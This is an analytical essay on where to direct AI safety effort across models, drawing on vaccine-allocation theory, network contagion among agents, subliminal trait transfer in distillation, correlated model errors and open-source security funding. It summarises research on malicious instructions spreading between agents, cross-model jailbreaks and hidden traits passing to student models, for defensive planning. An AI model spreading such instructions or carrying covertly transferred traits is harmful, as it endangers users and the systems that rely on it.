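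Passaro and colleagues and *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* both tested attackers placed at the hubs. Neither measured whether protecting the hubs made the other agents safer. Keeping attackers out of the hubs should force them to control many more agents, but this is an inference from these results and network theory.

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested protecting a few agents in a group without hubs. They simulated 128 agents that chatted in random pairs while a malicious image spread among them. Four protected agents, about 3% of the total, could recognise the attack and create a harmless "cure" for other agents to pass on. About 90% of the agents still became infected at some point. By the 50th round, however, no more than about 3% were misbehaving, compared with at least 94% without the protected agents.

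Those four agents did little to block the infection but were effective at supplying a treatment, so the result is not evidence for herd immunity in the usual sense. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that a shared cure also has drawbacks, because it makes agents keep returning to the same material and doesn't remove the source of the infection.

Protecting every agent can take little effort. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions and found that it made them almost totally immune, even to ideas designed to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes another simulation, in which seven agents ran a chemical research facility while one of them spread malicious instructions. With no protection, the facility avoided an explosion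 in 76.7% of runs. Giving every agent an invented memory of refusing such an instruction raised this to 83.3%, and a memory of also warning the other agents raised it to 90.0%.

Broad protection may be the only kind that works in a network where agents have similar numbers of contacts, because there are no hubs to prioritize. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an attack would spread among agents that each have about five contacts and a 5% chance of recovering per cycle. It estimates spreading rates 21 to 32 times the threshold above which an attack keeps spreading. By its equations, about 97% to 99% of agents would have to be immune to stop the attack. These figures are extrapolated from small experiments, so the exact numbers matter less than the shape of the network.

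The nodes in all these networks are running agents, and the relevant links are between agents that read one another's text. Download counts therefore don't identify the hubs. The most-downloaded model on Hugging Face, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, sends no messages. An agent that assigns tasks to 500 others inside a company could be a major hub, even if it runs on a fine-tune that nobody else uses. A company could find its hubs by sampling message logs and noting which senders appear repeatedly, much as acquaintance immunization does.

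Popular models still matter, mostly because they affect p. Protecting the agent that hands out tasks removes a sender with a very high k, while making a widely used model more resistant lowers p for every agent that runs on it, wherever that agent sits in its network. A safety team that works with a model's developer can therefore slow contagion in thousands of networks without mapping them.

Better resistance is unlikely to be permanent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that attackers can adapt to published defences for agents, whereas fixing a software bug makes a computer immune to the worm that exploited it. The paper recommends limits on how many agents one message can reach, and checks that stop agents from treating one another's text as instructions. Both measures apply to a whole channel, so the team can concentrate on the software that carries the messages.

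### Training on another model's outputs

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In subliminal learning, the student picks up a trait that the text never mentions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a teacher to be obsessed with cats or another animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal. Removing explicit references to the trait from the data therefore doesn't prevent transfer.

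Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer of traits largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so training the student towards the teacher's answers also moves it towards the teacher's other traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this finding, as it reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

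Later experiments show that transfer doesn't require a shared base, but having one makes a large difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or design, and found some transfer in every comparison. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference by training students on general answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters.

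| Experiment | Measure | Same base model | Different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Median rise in preference, among students that exceeded every control | 35.3 points | 0.8 points |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Answers naming cats | 57–80% | A few percent |
| *Beyond Owls* | Gain in counting accuracy | 16.8 points | None |

The figures from Tang and colleagues come from comparing Pythia models of the same size, some of which differed in starting weights and training data order. Traits may pass between a wider range of models through ordinary prose than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two experiments in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text.

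This channel adds links that a family tree of models lacks. A trait could pass between two fine-tunes of the same base model, or from a derivative back to the base model's next version if the developer trains that version on the derivative's answers. A loop is therefore possible, but each step requires someone to train a model, so the trait can't spread by itself as a message between agents can.

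A safety team could reasonably prioritize teacher models whose outputs many developers use, since one bad teacher may affect many students. A developer could also choose a teacher from a different model family, though that wouldn't reliably block traits carried by ordinary prose. The experiments don't establish an epidemic threshold, because they mostly transfer harmless preferences in a single step and don't show how often harmful traits pass through several rounds of real model development.

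### Failing together without contagion

If a thousand companies use the same model and it has a serious flaw, their systems may all fail on the same day without exchanging any messages. A tester can distinguish the effects of a shared flaw from contagion by running the same agents on the same tasks without letting them communicate, because any failures that remain did not spread from one agent to another.

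In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat a shared model as a common shock, a separate danger from contagion between agents. In their theory, adding more agents that run on the same model doesn't dilute the risk. Separating agents can limit contagion but doesn't remove the common shock. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative.

Shared systems can do harm even without malfunctioning. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, considered two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose the algorithm correctly puts Ana first but wrongly puts Carl above Ben. If both firms use it, they hire Ana and Carl. If the firm that hired Carl had ranked the candidates itself, it might have hired Ben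 instead.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the firms' own judgement that both firms would choose to use, even though they would be better off on average if neither did. The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied a related hiring market and concluded that widespread reliance on one algorithm, or monoculture, didn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

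Ten copies of one model are worth much less than ten independent opinions. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their combined value is roughly that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents that used the same model, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.1, ten would be worth about 5.3.

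Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

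Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20% got none.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such measurements depend on what one counts as independence, since two models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. But for someone who relies on one model to catch another's mistakes, a shared failure is equally harmful whatever its cause.

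Correlated failure is a reason both to protect the common model and to keep others in use. Suppose 1,000 companies rely on one model that has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. An average of ten companies would be affected per year, but all 1,000 would be affected at once in about one year out of a hundred. If the companies were spread evenly over ten independent models with the same failure rate, the average would still be ten, but it would be almost impossible for all 1,000 to be affected at once.

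Halving the common model's failure rate prevents five company failures a year on average, compared with half a failure for the same improvement to one of the ten separate models. So while all the companies depend on one model, that model deserves most of the safety work. This work makes the shared failure rarer, but when it happens it still affects all 1,000 companies. The damage may be much more than 1,000 times that of one company's failure if the companies normally cover for one another, as hospitals do.

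Keeping other models in use limits the size of a disaster and can also slow the spread of harm between systems. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a harmful prompt that works on one model family may fail on another, so it spreads less easily through a group of models from different families. But many jailbreaks work across families, and the most accurate models tend to make the same errors. A company choosing a backup should therefore test whether it fails on the same cases as its main model. A safety team may also need to spend time on less popular models to make them safe enough to switch to.

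## How much each further unit of effort buys

The model that causes the most harm isn't always the best place for the next hour of safety work. The best choice depends on whether each added hour achieves less than the one before, or whether effort achieves little until it reaches a threshold. Epidemiologists have studied the same problem with vaccines, because stockpiles are often too small for everyone.

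### Protecting one population fully

Network immunization selects individuals within one connected network. Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, asked instead how to divide a stockpile between separate communities before an epidemic starts. They assumed that the vaccine always works and that people can catch the disease only once. If a community has N people and V of them receive the vaccine, the number who eventually fall ill, Z, satisfies

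Z = (N − V)(1 − exp(−R₀Z/N)).

R₀ is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. N − V people can still catch the disease, and the second bracket is the chance that each of them does. Z appears on both sides because each person's risk depends on how many others fall ill.

If R₀ is 2 and nobody is vaccinated, about 80% of the community falls ill. An epidemic can't take off once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the community is immune, which here is 50%. In this model, the first dose prevents about 1.3 infections, the last dose before that threshold prevents about 2, and doses beyond it prevent none. Each dose makes the next more valuable up to the threshold, and the value rises faster in a small community, where one dose covers a larger share of people.

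Keeling and Shattock's main example has one community of 100,000 people and another of 200,000. The table shows the total infections their formula gives for three ways of using the vaccine. In the middle columns, one community gets doses up to its threshold before the other gets any.

| Doses | Smaller community first | Larger community first | Same share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 159,000 | 167,000 | 169,000 |
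| 100,000 | 87,000 | 80,000 | 91,000 |

With 50,000 doses, it is best to protect the smaller community fully and give the larger one nothing, but with 100,000 it is best to do the opposite. The switch comes at about 80,000 doses, where a slightly larger stockpile means the smaller community should get no vaccine at all. With 150,000 doses, both communities reach their thresholds, so there is no need to choose between them.

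Duijzer, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-optimal vaccine allocation over multiple populations*, explained why the best plan jumps around like this. They also allowed for some people being infected before vaccination begins. If G(f) is the share of the population that escapes infection without the vaccine when a fraction f of susceptible people receive it, the average indirect benefit per dose is proportional to

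D(f) = (G(f) − G(0))/f.

This average rises as long as the next dose does more than the average dose so far, and it peaks when the two are equal. Duijzer and colleagues call the vaccinated fraction at this peak dose-optimal. When R₀ is 2 and 1% of people are infected at the start, the dose-optimal fraction is about 42%, while the total indirect benefit is greatest at about 49%. The doses between 42% and 49% still help, but they would do more as part of a large enough batch in another population. The best plan therefore brings a few populations close to their dose-optimal fractions and gives the others little or nothing. As the stockpile grows, there are enough doses to do this for a different set of populations, and the best plan switches to that set.

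One example had 8,000 vaccine doses to divide among populations of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000. The best plan gave every dose to the middle population, and 3,512 additional unvaccinated people escaped infection, compared with 2,893 under equal coverage. That is an improvement of 21%, but it falls to less than 6% when the 8,000 vaccinated people are also counted as protected. With 30,000 doses, the best plan was almost the same as equal coverage.

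Herd effects of this kind could arise between AI agents that exchange messages, with each company's agents forming a population. For other harms, only the pattern of returns applies, and only by analogy. If safety work on a model achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again, a team should take some models past the productive stage before starting on the others.

### When equal shares do better

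These results assume that the populations don't mix. Keeling and Shattock also examined populations that do, with enough vaccine for 15% of everyone. Without mixing, it was best to give all the doses to the smaller community. With a little mixing, it was best to give them all to the larger one, and with more mixing, equal coverage was best. When communities mix, one that has reached its threshold is no longer safe if infections keep arriving from its neighbour, and its own immunity also protects people elsewhere.

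A little mixing between populations changes the plan. Duijzer and colleagues found that the sudden switches were still common when transmission between populations was 2% as strong as within them. At 5% the switches occurred only with small stockpiles, and at 10% they disappeared, although small stockpiles still went mainly to some of the populations.

Uncertainty is another reason for equal shares. Wu, Riley and Leung (2007), in *Spatial considerations for the allocation of pre-pandemic influenza vaccination*, examined a US plan to give each state vaccine roughly in proportion to its population. They concluded that proportional shares were likely to prevent the fewest infections, and that giving some regions enough for herd immunity and others nothing could prevent substantially more. They still judged the government's plan a good compromise. The benefits of even a mixed policy, which would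 distribute half the stockpile proportionally, depended on facts nobody could know before the pandemic.

*Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics* (Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues, 2023) compared every possible division of vaccine doses between two populations. The best division was often very unequal, but dividing doses in proportion to population size was usually almost as good. Concentrating doses did badly when vaccination started late or proceeded slowly, because many people in the favoured population had already caught the disease. It was also riskier if planners misjudged how many people were already immune, since they might send doses to a population that no longer needed them.

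A real outbreak gives reason for similar caution. *Reconstructing the transmission dynamics of rubella in Japan, 2012-2013* estimated that, with enough vaccine to raise national immunity by 3% or 5%, concentrating on the six most populous prefectures would have led to the fewest infections. But the uncertainty in the estimates was larger than the differences between the plans. Chance also affects the benefit of vaccination, especially in small populations. *Optimal Vaccination in a Stochastic Epidemic Model of Two Non-Interacting Populations* allowed for random variation in who infects whom and found no sharp threshold. Further doses began to bring less benefit well before herd immunity.

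AI models are rarely as separate as these isolated communities. People who misuse one model can switch to another, and agents that run on different models can exchange messages. A safety team also knows less about its models than health officials know about city populations. These links and this limited knowledge are both reasons to distrust a plan that fully protects one model and ignores another, unless its estimated benefit is much larger than that of the alternatives.

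Joshi and colleagues also found that when two populations differed only in how early or how quickly they could be vaccinated, the earlier or faster one should get more doses. For AI, this would favour work with providers that can deliver a patch to all their users overnight.

### Protecting spreaders or the vulnerable

Health officials also have to choose between vaccinating the people most likely to spread a disease and those most likely to die of it. Medlock and Galvani (2009), in *Optimizing influenza vaccine distribution*, used contact surveys and death rates from past influenza pandemics to find the best allocation by five measures, including deaths, infections and economic costs. They recommended vaccinating schoolchildren and adults aged 30 to 39 first. Schoolchildren spread influenza the most, and their parents carry it to other groups. Medlock told Time that stopping transmission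 would also protect vulnerable people.

In BioEd Online's *flu shot guidelines criticized*, Irene Eckstrand, scientific director of the disease-modelling network MIDAS, was wary of turning such models into policy because they leave out many real-world goals besides stopping transmission. Keeling and Shattock's results show that the best group to vaccinate first depends heavily on the vaccine supply and the model's assumptions. They assumed that infection was five times as harmful for vulnerable people, who made up 20% of the population. When there was too little vaccine for all the vulnerable people, it was best to vaccinate them first. With more vaccine, it was better to target the people who spread the disease most. Keeling and Shattock noted that spreaders might come first even with little vaccine if they transmitted much more or if infection was less harmful to the vulnerable group.

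An agent that assigns tasks to hundreds of others is like a person who spreads a disease widely, while an agent with access to a chemical laboratory is more like a person vulnerable to it. Protecting the first agent protects the second only if the safeguard stops the first from passing on harmful instructions and the second has no other way to receive them. If the laboratory agent also reads email from strangers, it needs its own protection.

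The quality of the protection also matters. *Non-selective distribution of infectious disease prevention may outperform risk-based targeting* proves that planners should target the people most exposed to a disease only if the protection is effective enough. Using data on men who have sex with men in 58 countries, it found that offering HIV-prevention drugs regardless of risk often prevented more infections than targeting, probably because imperfect protection eventually fails someone who is exposed very often.

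A partial improvement to a safeguard may do more good on a model whose attackers give up easily than on one with persistent attackers, who are likely to get past an imperfect safeguard eventually.

### Three models and six units of effort

The pattern of returns can reverse the answer to whether a safety team should concentrate or spread its effort. In an invented example, three models cause 60%, 30% and 10% of all harm, and a team has six units of effort to divide among them. A unit might be a month of work by a small group.

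Suppose first that returns diminish, so that x units of effort reduce a model's harm to e^(−x/2) of its original level. Each unit then removes about 39% of whatever harm is left. The total remaining is

0.6e^(−x₁/2) + 0.3e^(−x₂/2) + 0.1e^(−x₃/2), with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 6.

If all six units go to the first model, its harm falls from 60% of the total to about 3%, but the other two models still cause 40%, so about 43% remains. If each model gets two units, every model's harm falls to e^(−1) of its original level, so about 37% of the total remains.

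In the best split, a little more effort must prevent the same amount of harm on every model, because otherwise the team could gain by moving some effort. Here the benefit of a little more effort is proportional to the harm a model still causes. The best split therefore leaves all three models with the same remaining harm, h. This means that

xᵢ = 2 ln(shareᵢ/h).

The three amounts must add up to six:

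2 ln(0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1/h³) = 6

h³ = 0.018e^(−3)

h ≈ 0.096

The first model gets about 3.66 units, the second 2.27 and the third 0.07. The total remaining harm is 3h, or 29%.

Now suppose that returns have a threshold, so that three units protect a model completely and anything less does nothing. An equal split then protects no model, while protecting the two largest models leaves only the 10% that comes from the third.

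Finally, suppose that returns diminish as in the first case, but everyone who causes harm moves to the least protected model. Only the smallest of the three amounts of effort matters, and the share of harm remaining is e^(−x/2), where x is the effort spent on that model. The equal split is best, with 37% remaining. The split that was best in the first case leaves 96%, because it gives the third model almost no protection.

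| Units for each model | Diminishing returns | Threshold returns | Everyone moves to the weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 43% | 40% | 100% |
| 3, 3, 0 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 37% | 100% | 37% |
| 3.66, 2.27, 0.07 | 29% | 40% | 96% |

A team that is sure misusers won't switch models, but unsure whether returns diminish or have a threshold, could safely put three units of effort into each of the two largest models. That plan is best in one case and within about one percentage point of the best in the other. If misusers do switch, it achieves nothing.

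Switching matters even if only some people do it. Suppose some of the harm comes from people who always find the weakest model, while the rest is divided 60, 30 and 10 as before. If these people cause more than about 12% of the harm, the equal split does better than the plan that gives the third model 0.07 units. Even if they cause only 10%, the best plan gives the third model about one unit. Nobody seems to have measured this share for AI misuse, so a team would be unwise to leave a capable model almost unprotected just because it currently causes little harm.

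A threshold favours concentration only when the team has too little effort to reach it for every model. If each model needed four units, the team could protect only one and would waste the other two units. If two units were enough, the equal split would protect all three models, just as equal coverage is best when a vaccine stockpile is large enough.

### Which pattern fits safety work

Finding and fixing flaws probably has diminishing returns, at least for a given method of testing. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, give a mathematical reason. They consider a fixed list of possible attacks on an AI system, and assume that each round of testing has at least a probability ε of finding any particular attack that still works. If the defender repairs every attack found and no repair is later undone, the chance that a given attack still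 works after t rounds is at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ.

If the probability is exactly ε, each round removes the same share of the remaining attacks on average, so the number found per round keeps falling. With ε at 39%, this is the diminishing-returns curve from the three-model example.

The calculation changes greatly if one repair stops a whole family of related attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider N attacks that fall into m equally large families, where each round of testing tries one attack at random. If each repair stops only the attack that testers found, removing all the attacks takes an average of N × H_N rounds, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If each repair stops the whole family, the average is m × H_m rounds.

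Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in ten families of 100. Repairing attacks one at a time would take about 7,500 rounds, while repairing a whole family at once would take about 29 rounds in total. One at a time, the first 500 attacks would take about 700 rounds and the remaining 500 about 6,800. Returns also diminish when repairing whole families, but the team finishes so much sooner that it can move on to other models. Families that testers rarely encounter can still take a long time to find. If nine families each have a 10% chance of being found per round and the tenth has a 0.1% chance, finding the tenth takes 1,000 rounds on average.

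Real systems are unlikely to meet all these conditions. A repair that works only half the time doubles the expected wait, and Majumdar and Chavan point out that later fine-tuning can undo earlier repairs. A team then has to keep working on each model it covers just to preserve those repairs, which is a reason to cover fewer models. Longer conversations and new tools also create new attacks, so even if every existing attack is eventually blocked, there may never be a time when no attack works. A team that plans to finish the largest model before starting on the next might therefore never reach the second one.

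Majumdar and Chavan also examine how a defender should spend money when attackers respond to its defences. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before choosing. The defender chooses m, the rate at which it finds flaws before an attacker does, and μ, the rate at which it repairs them after a successful attack. The attacker gives up if

m × μ ≥ vr/c,

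where v is what the attacker gains per unit of time from a working attack, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is the cost of searching.

Effort that falls short of this deterrence point still lowers the attacker's chance of success. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, vr/c is 4 and both rates start at 1, which gives the attacker a 50% chance. Raising m to 2 lowers that to 29%, raising it to 3 lowers it to 13%, and at 4 the attacker gives up. Each step helps less than the one before. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender's expected loss always shows these diminishing returns as the defender improves either rate, so their model doesn't support an all-or-nothing policy. The model covers only one system, though, and an attacker who gives up on it might turn to another.

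In Majumdar and Chavan's calculations, the best plan when attacks were cheapest put all the extra money into faster repair. Compared with a plan that could improve only discovery, it cut the average time an attacker could exploit a flaw from 0.79 to 0.30 units per opportunity, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. They chose the numbers for illustration, but the reasoning is plausible for models that anyone can jailbreak for less than $100. Defenders of such models may have no hope of finding every jailbreak first, but blocking each one quickly still reduces what an attacker can gain.

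FAR.AI's tests of leading models are consistent with diminishing returns. Random search found reusable jailbreaks in two of the four models and none in the other two, so more tests of the same kind would probably find much less per dollar on the better-protected models. However, these tests compared different models and didn't follow one model as its developer improved it.

Work on safeguards may achieve relatively little until it passes a threshold. The strongest safeguards seem to have taken a long time to build, and a half-built filter with an obvious gap may stop few determined attackers. Automated tests are often reusable, so most of the work doesn't have to be repeated for each model. It could therefore make sense to run automated tests on many models but fund safeguards at only as many developers as the budget can support properly.

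A testing team can check for diminishing returns in its own records. Suppose it finds 20 new flaws in the first week, then 12, 7 and 4, so each week brings about 60% as many as the last. If the pattern continues, about six more remain, and testing another model is probably a better use of the team's time. The estimate covers only flaws that the team's current methods can detect. If the weekly count rose suddenly after the team tried a new kind of attack, that would mean the model still had flaws that the earlier methods had missed.

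### Choosing which reports to investigate

Regulators face a related problem when they receive more reports of AI risks than they can investigate. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates four ways of choosing among such reports. The simulation divides effort among reports, not models, so it is only indirectly relevant to deciding which models to protect.

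Each month, the simulated regulator received an average of 25 reports from ordinary users, 12 from organized public testing and 5 from experts. It could handle about half the work they required. Every report had a cost, a potential damage d and an accessibility a, which measures from 0 to 1 how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. Cebrian and colleagues combined damage and accessibility into a priority score, log(1 + ad). They ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months, using the first three to set the regulator's capacity.

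The diversity policy in the table balances high priority against coverage of different kinds of risk. The last column divides the average potential damage the regulator addressed by the average amount of work required.

| Policy | Average potential damage per report handled | Average cost | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random choice | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
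| Highest priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

Choosing reports by priority addressed more than twice as much potential damage per unit of work as taking them in order. Adding diversity reduced this by only about 5%, which seems a small loss for covering more kinds of risk. Both policies favoured reports from experts and public testing over those from ordinary users, partly because Cebrian and colleagues assumed a damage scale for expert reports five times that for user reports.

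The logarithm in the score also favours spreading effort. A report with ad = 10,000 scores 9.2, while one with ad = 200 scores 5.3. If investigating the first takes as much effort as investigating two like the second, a regulator that maximizes its total score will choose the two lower-scoring reports, although together they involve only 4% as much expected damage. A regulator mainly concerned with catastrophes would need a score that gives more weight to severity.

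Cebrian and colleagues then let the regulator's choices affect later reports. People's willingness to report rose and fell with the share of their group's reports that the regulator handled. Risks became rarer when the regulator dealt with them and returned when it didn't. Over time, experts gained incentive to report, while ordinary users and public testers lost it. Security and alignment problems declined, but problems with user experience and content moderation came back. The equations largely guarantee some feedback of this kind, so the simulation illustrates a danger but doesn't show how strong the effect is in practice.

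They also tried the priority and first-come policies on 152,296 ChatGPT conversations that contained toxic content, and the priority policy again dealt with the highest-scoring cases early. But the damage scores came from a program that detects content such as insults, threats and obscenity, so a polite request for help with a weapon could have scored low. The test shows the policy can sort a large set of real conversations, but not that it finds the most dangerous ones.

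A similar feedback loop could mislead a team that works only on popular models. If the team never responds to reports about obscure models, people may stop sending them, and the lack of reports will then look like evidence that those models are safe. The team could guard against this by testing a small random sample of all models each month.

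## What software security learned from the same choice

For more than a decade, people who fund open-source software have had to choose between a few critical projects and many obscure ones. Developers publish this software in packages that anyone can use for free, and many packages rely on others. There are millions of packages, but almost everything depends on a few of them, and there is little money for security.

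### How far one package can reach

In April 2018, npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, held about 677,000 packages and had 199,000 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) measured how far a problem in one package could spread. Installing a package also installs the packages it depends on, the packages those depend on, and so on. If package C needs B and B needs A, anyone who installs C also trusts A and B. A's reach is the number of packages that depend on it directly or indirectly, in this case two.

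An average installation brought in about 80 other packages from about 40 maintainers. Each of the five packages with the greatest reach affected more than 134,000 others. Together, 20 maintainers could affect over half of the library.

Zimmermann and colleagues then calculated how many unvetted packages an average installation would still include if npm checked the most influential packages first. The last column below is worked out from their figures.

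| Packages vetted | Unvetted packages per installation | Reduction per 100 packages vetted in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – |
| 300 | 40 | 13 |
| 1,500 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 4,000 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Vetting fewer than one package in 2,000 halves this measure of risk. Vetting maintainers takes even fewer checks. Vetting about 140 of them halves the number of unvetted maintainers behind an average installation, and vetting about 600 cuts it to fewer than five.

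These calculations assume that vetting never misses anything and that all unvetted packages are equally risky. Vetting also has to continue, because one new release of each of the top 400 packages would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines of code.

Attackers don't always choose the most influential packages. In 2018, an attacker persuaded the owner of the event-stream package to hand over publishing rights. At least 1,165 other packages had as much reach, so a team that had vetted only the top 300 would probably have missed event-stream. The team would probably also have missed eslint-scope, which ranked below 347 other packages by a slightly broader measure of reach. An attacker hijacked a maintainer's account in July 2018 and used eslint-scope to spread malicious code. Vetting the top 1,500 packages would probably have covered both.

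### Heartbleed and Log4j

In April 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed was made public in OpenSSL, which a large share of web servers used to encrypt traffic. The flaw let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer. Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, persuaded large technology companies to pay for a Core Infrastructure Initiative. The initiative funded a short list of neglected but critical projects, starting with OpenSSL, the remote-login program OpenSSH and software that keeps computers' clocks correct.

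The next major flaw was in Log4j, a package that Java programs use to keep a log of events. In December 2021, security researchers disclosed that an attacker could take over many Java programs by getting them to log a short piece of text. Volunteers maintained Log4j, and it hadn't been among the initiative's first recipients. Funding OpenSSL was still sensible, but a list of software that is obviously important for security can easily leave out a logging tool. Ranking packages by reach would probably have put Log4j much higher.

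Log4j is also an example of how much work can remain after a repair exists. Its maintainers released a fix within days, and further fixes when the first turned out to be incomplete. But many organisations didn't know they were using Log4j, because it sat several layers deep inside other products. More funding for the maintainers might have prevented the flaw, but it wouldn't have helped those organisations find where they needed to install the repair.

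npm has a similar problem with delivery. Many developers use a lock file, which keeps every dependency at a fixed version, and a repaired version doesn't reach their users until they regenerate the file. For most of the period that Zimmermann and colleagues examined, between 30% and 40% of packages relied on code with a publicly known, unpatched flaw.

### Alpha-Omega

Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega with $5 million in February 2022, two months after the Log4j disclosure. They planned to both concentrate and spread their effort. Alpha would work closely with the most critical projects, while Omega would scan thousands of others automatically.

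Alpha-Omega made ten grants to eight organisations in 2023, according to its *Reports*. In 2024 it spent nearly $4.5 million on grants and helped pay for security teams at ten organisations (*2024 Annual Report*, 2025). One of these teams, at the Eclipse Foundation, serves more than 400 projects and has made a second proof of identity at login mandatory for all of the foundation's code repositories. A $137,500 grant to FreeBSD, an operating system, paid for a review of its development process and a code audit, which found critical flaws that FreeBSD's security team then worked to fix.

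The results from scanning were more modest. OpenRefactory, which had two of the 2024 grants, analysed more than 9,000 packages that year and reported 75 bugs, or about one for every 120 packages. Thirty of the bugs were severe. The low yield might mean that most of the packages were sound or that the tools missed a lot. The annual report doesn't include how many bugs maintainers fixed.

For the first six months of the year, OpenRefactory audited packages at scale for Alpha-Omega. Alpha-Omega then had the company work with the maintainers of three major projects (Airflow, Jenkins and Kubernetes) and examine everything their latest releases depended on. The Airflow team, which also had its own grant, chose 16 of the project's more than 700 dependencies and contacted their maintainers directly. The team explains in Alpha-Omega's *Grantee Report 2024* (2025) that maintainers often ignore automated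 reports but are more responsive when they know a person has put time into one.

This was a compromise between concentrating and spreading. Alpha-Omega still examined obscure packages, but it found them by starting from important projects and following their links, much as acquaintance immunization finds well-connected people. It has also paid for improvements to the package libraries. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q2 2025* (2025) mentions trusted publishing, which lets a library check that a new version comes from the project's own build system. That makes it harder to publish malicious code with a stolen password, however many users the package has.

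None of these results shows how many attacks the grants prevented. They are better evidence of what work maintainers accept than of what work reduces harm most per dollar.

### Project Glasswing

AI has since made flaws much easier to find. In March 2026, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and its parent organisation, OpenSSF, to help projects deal with a surge in AI-generated reports, as AWS announced. This is almost three times what Alpha-Omega granted in 2024.

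In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in critical software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them, while others go straight to maintainers.

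The table compares the open-source results in May and November. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of Anthropic's public dashboard on the security site Openwall (2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
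| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Some of these may not need a patch, since 3,225 of the November reports had no outside check and may include false alarms. Anthropic may also be unaware of some patches.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compares the criticism with Anthropic's figures and concludes that part of the criticism rests on a misreading. It also points out that outsiders can't see the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair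 in their own products. But even 629 patches is a small number compared with 37,966 possible flaws.

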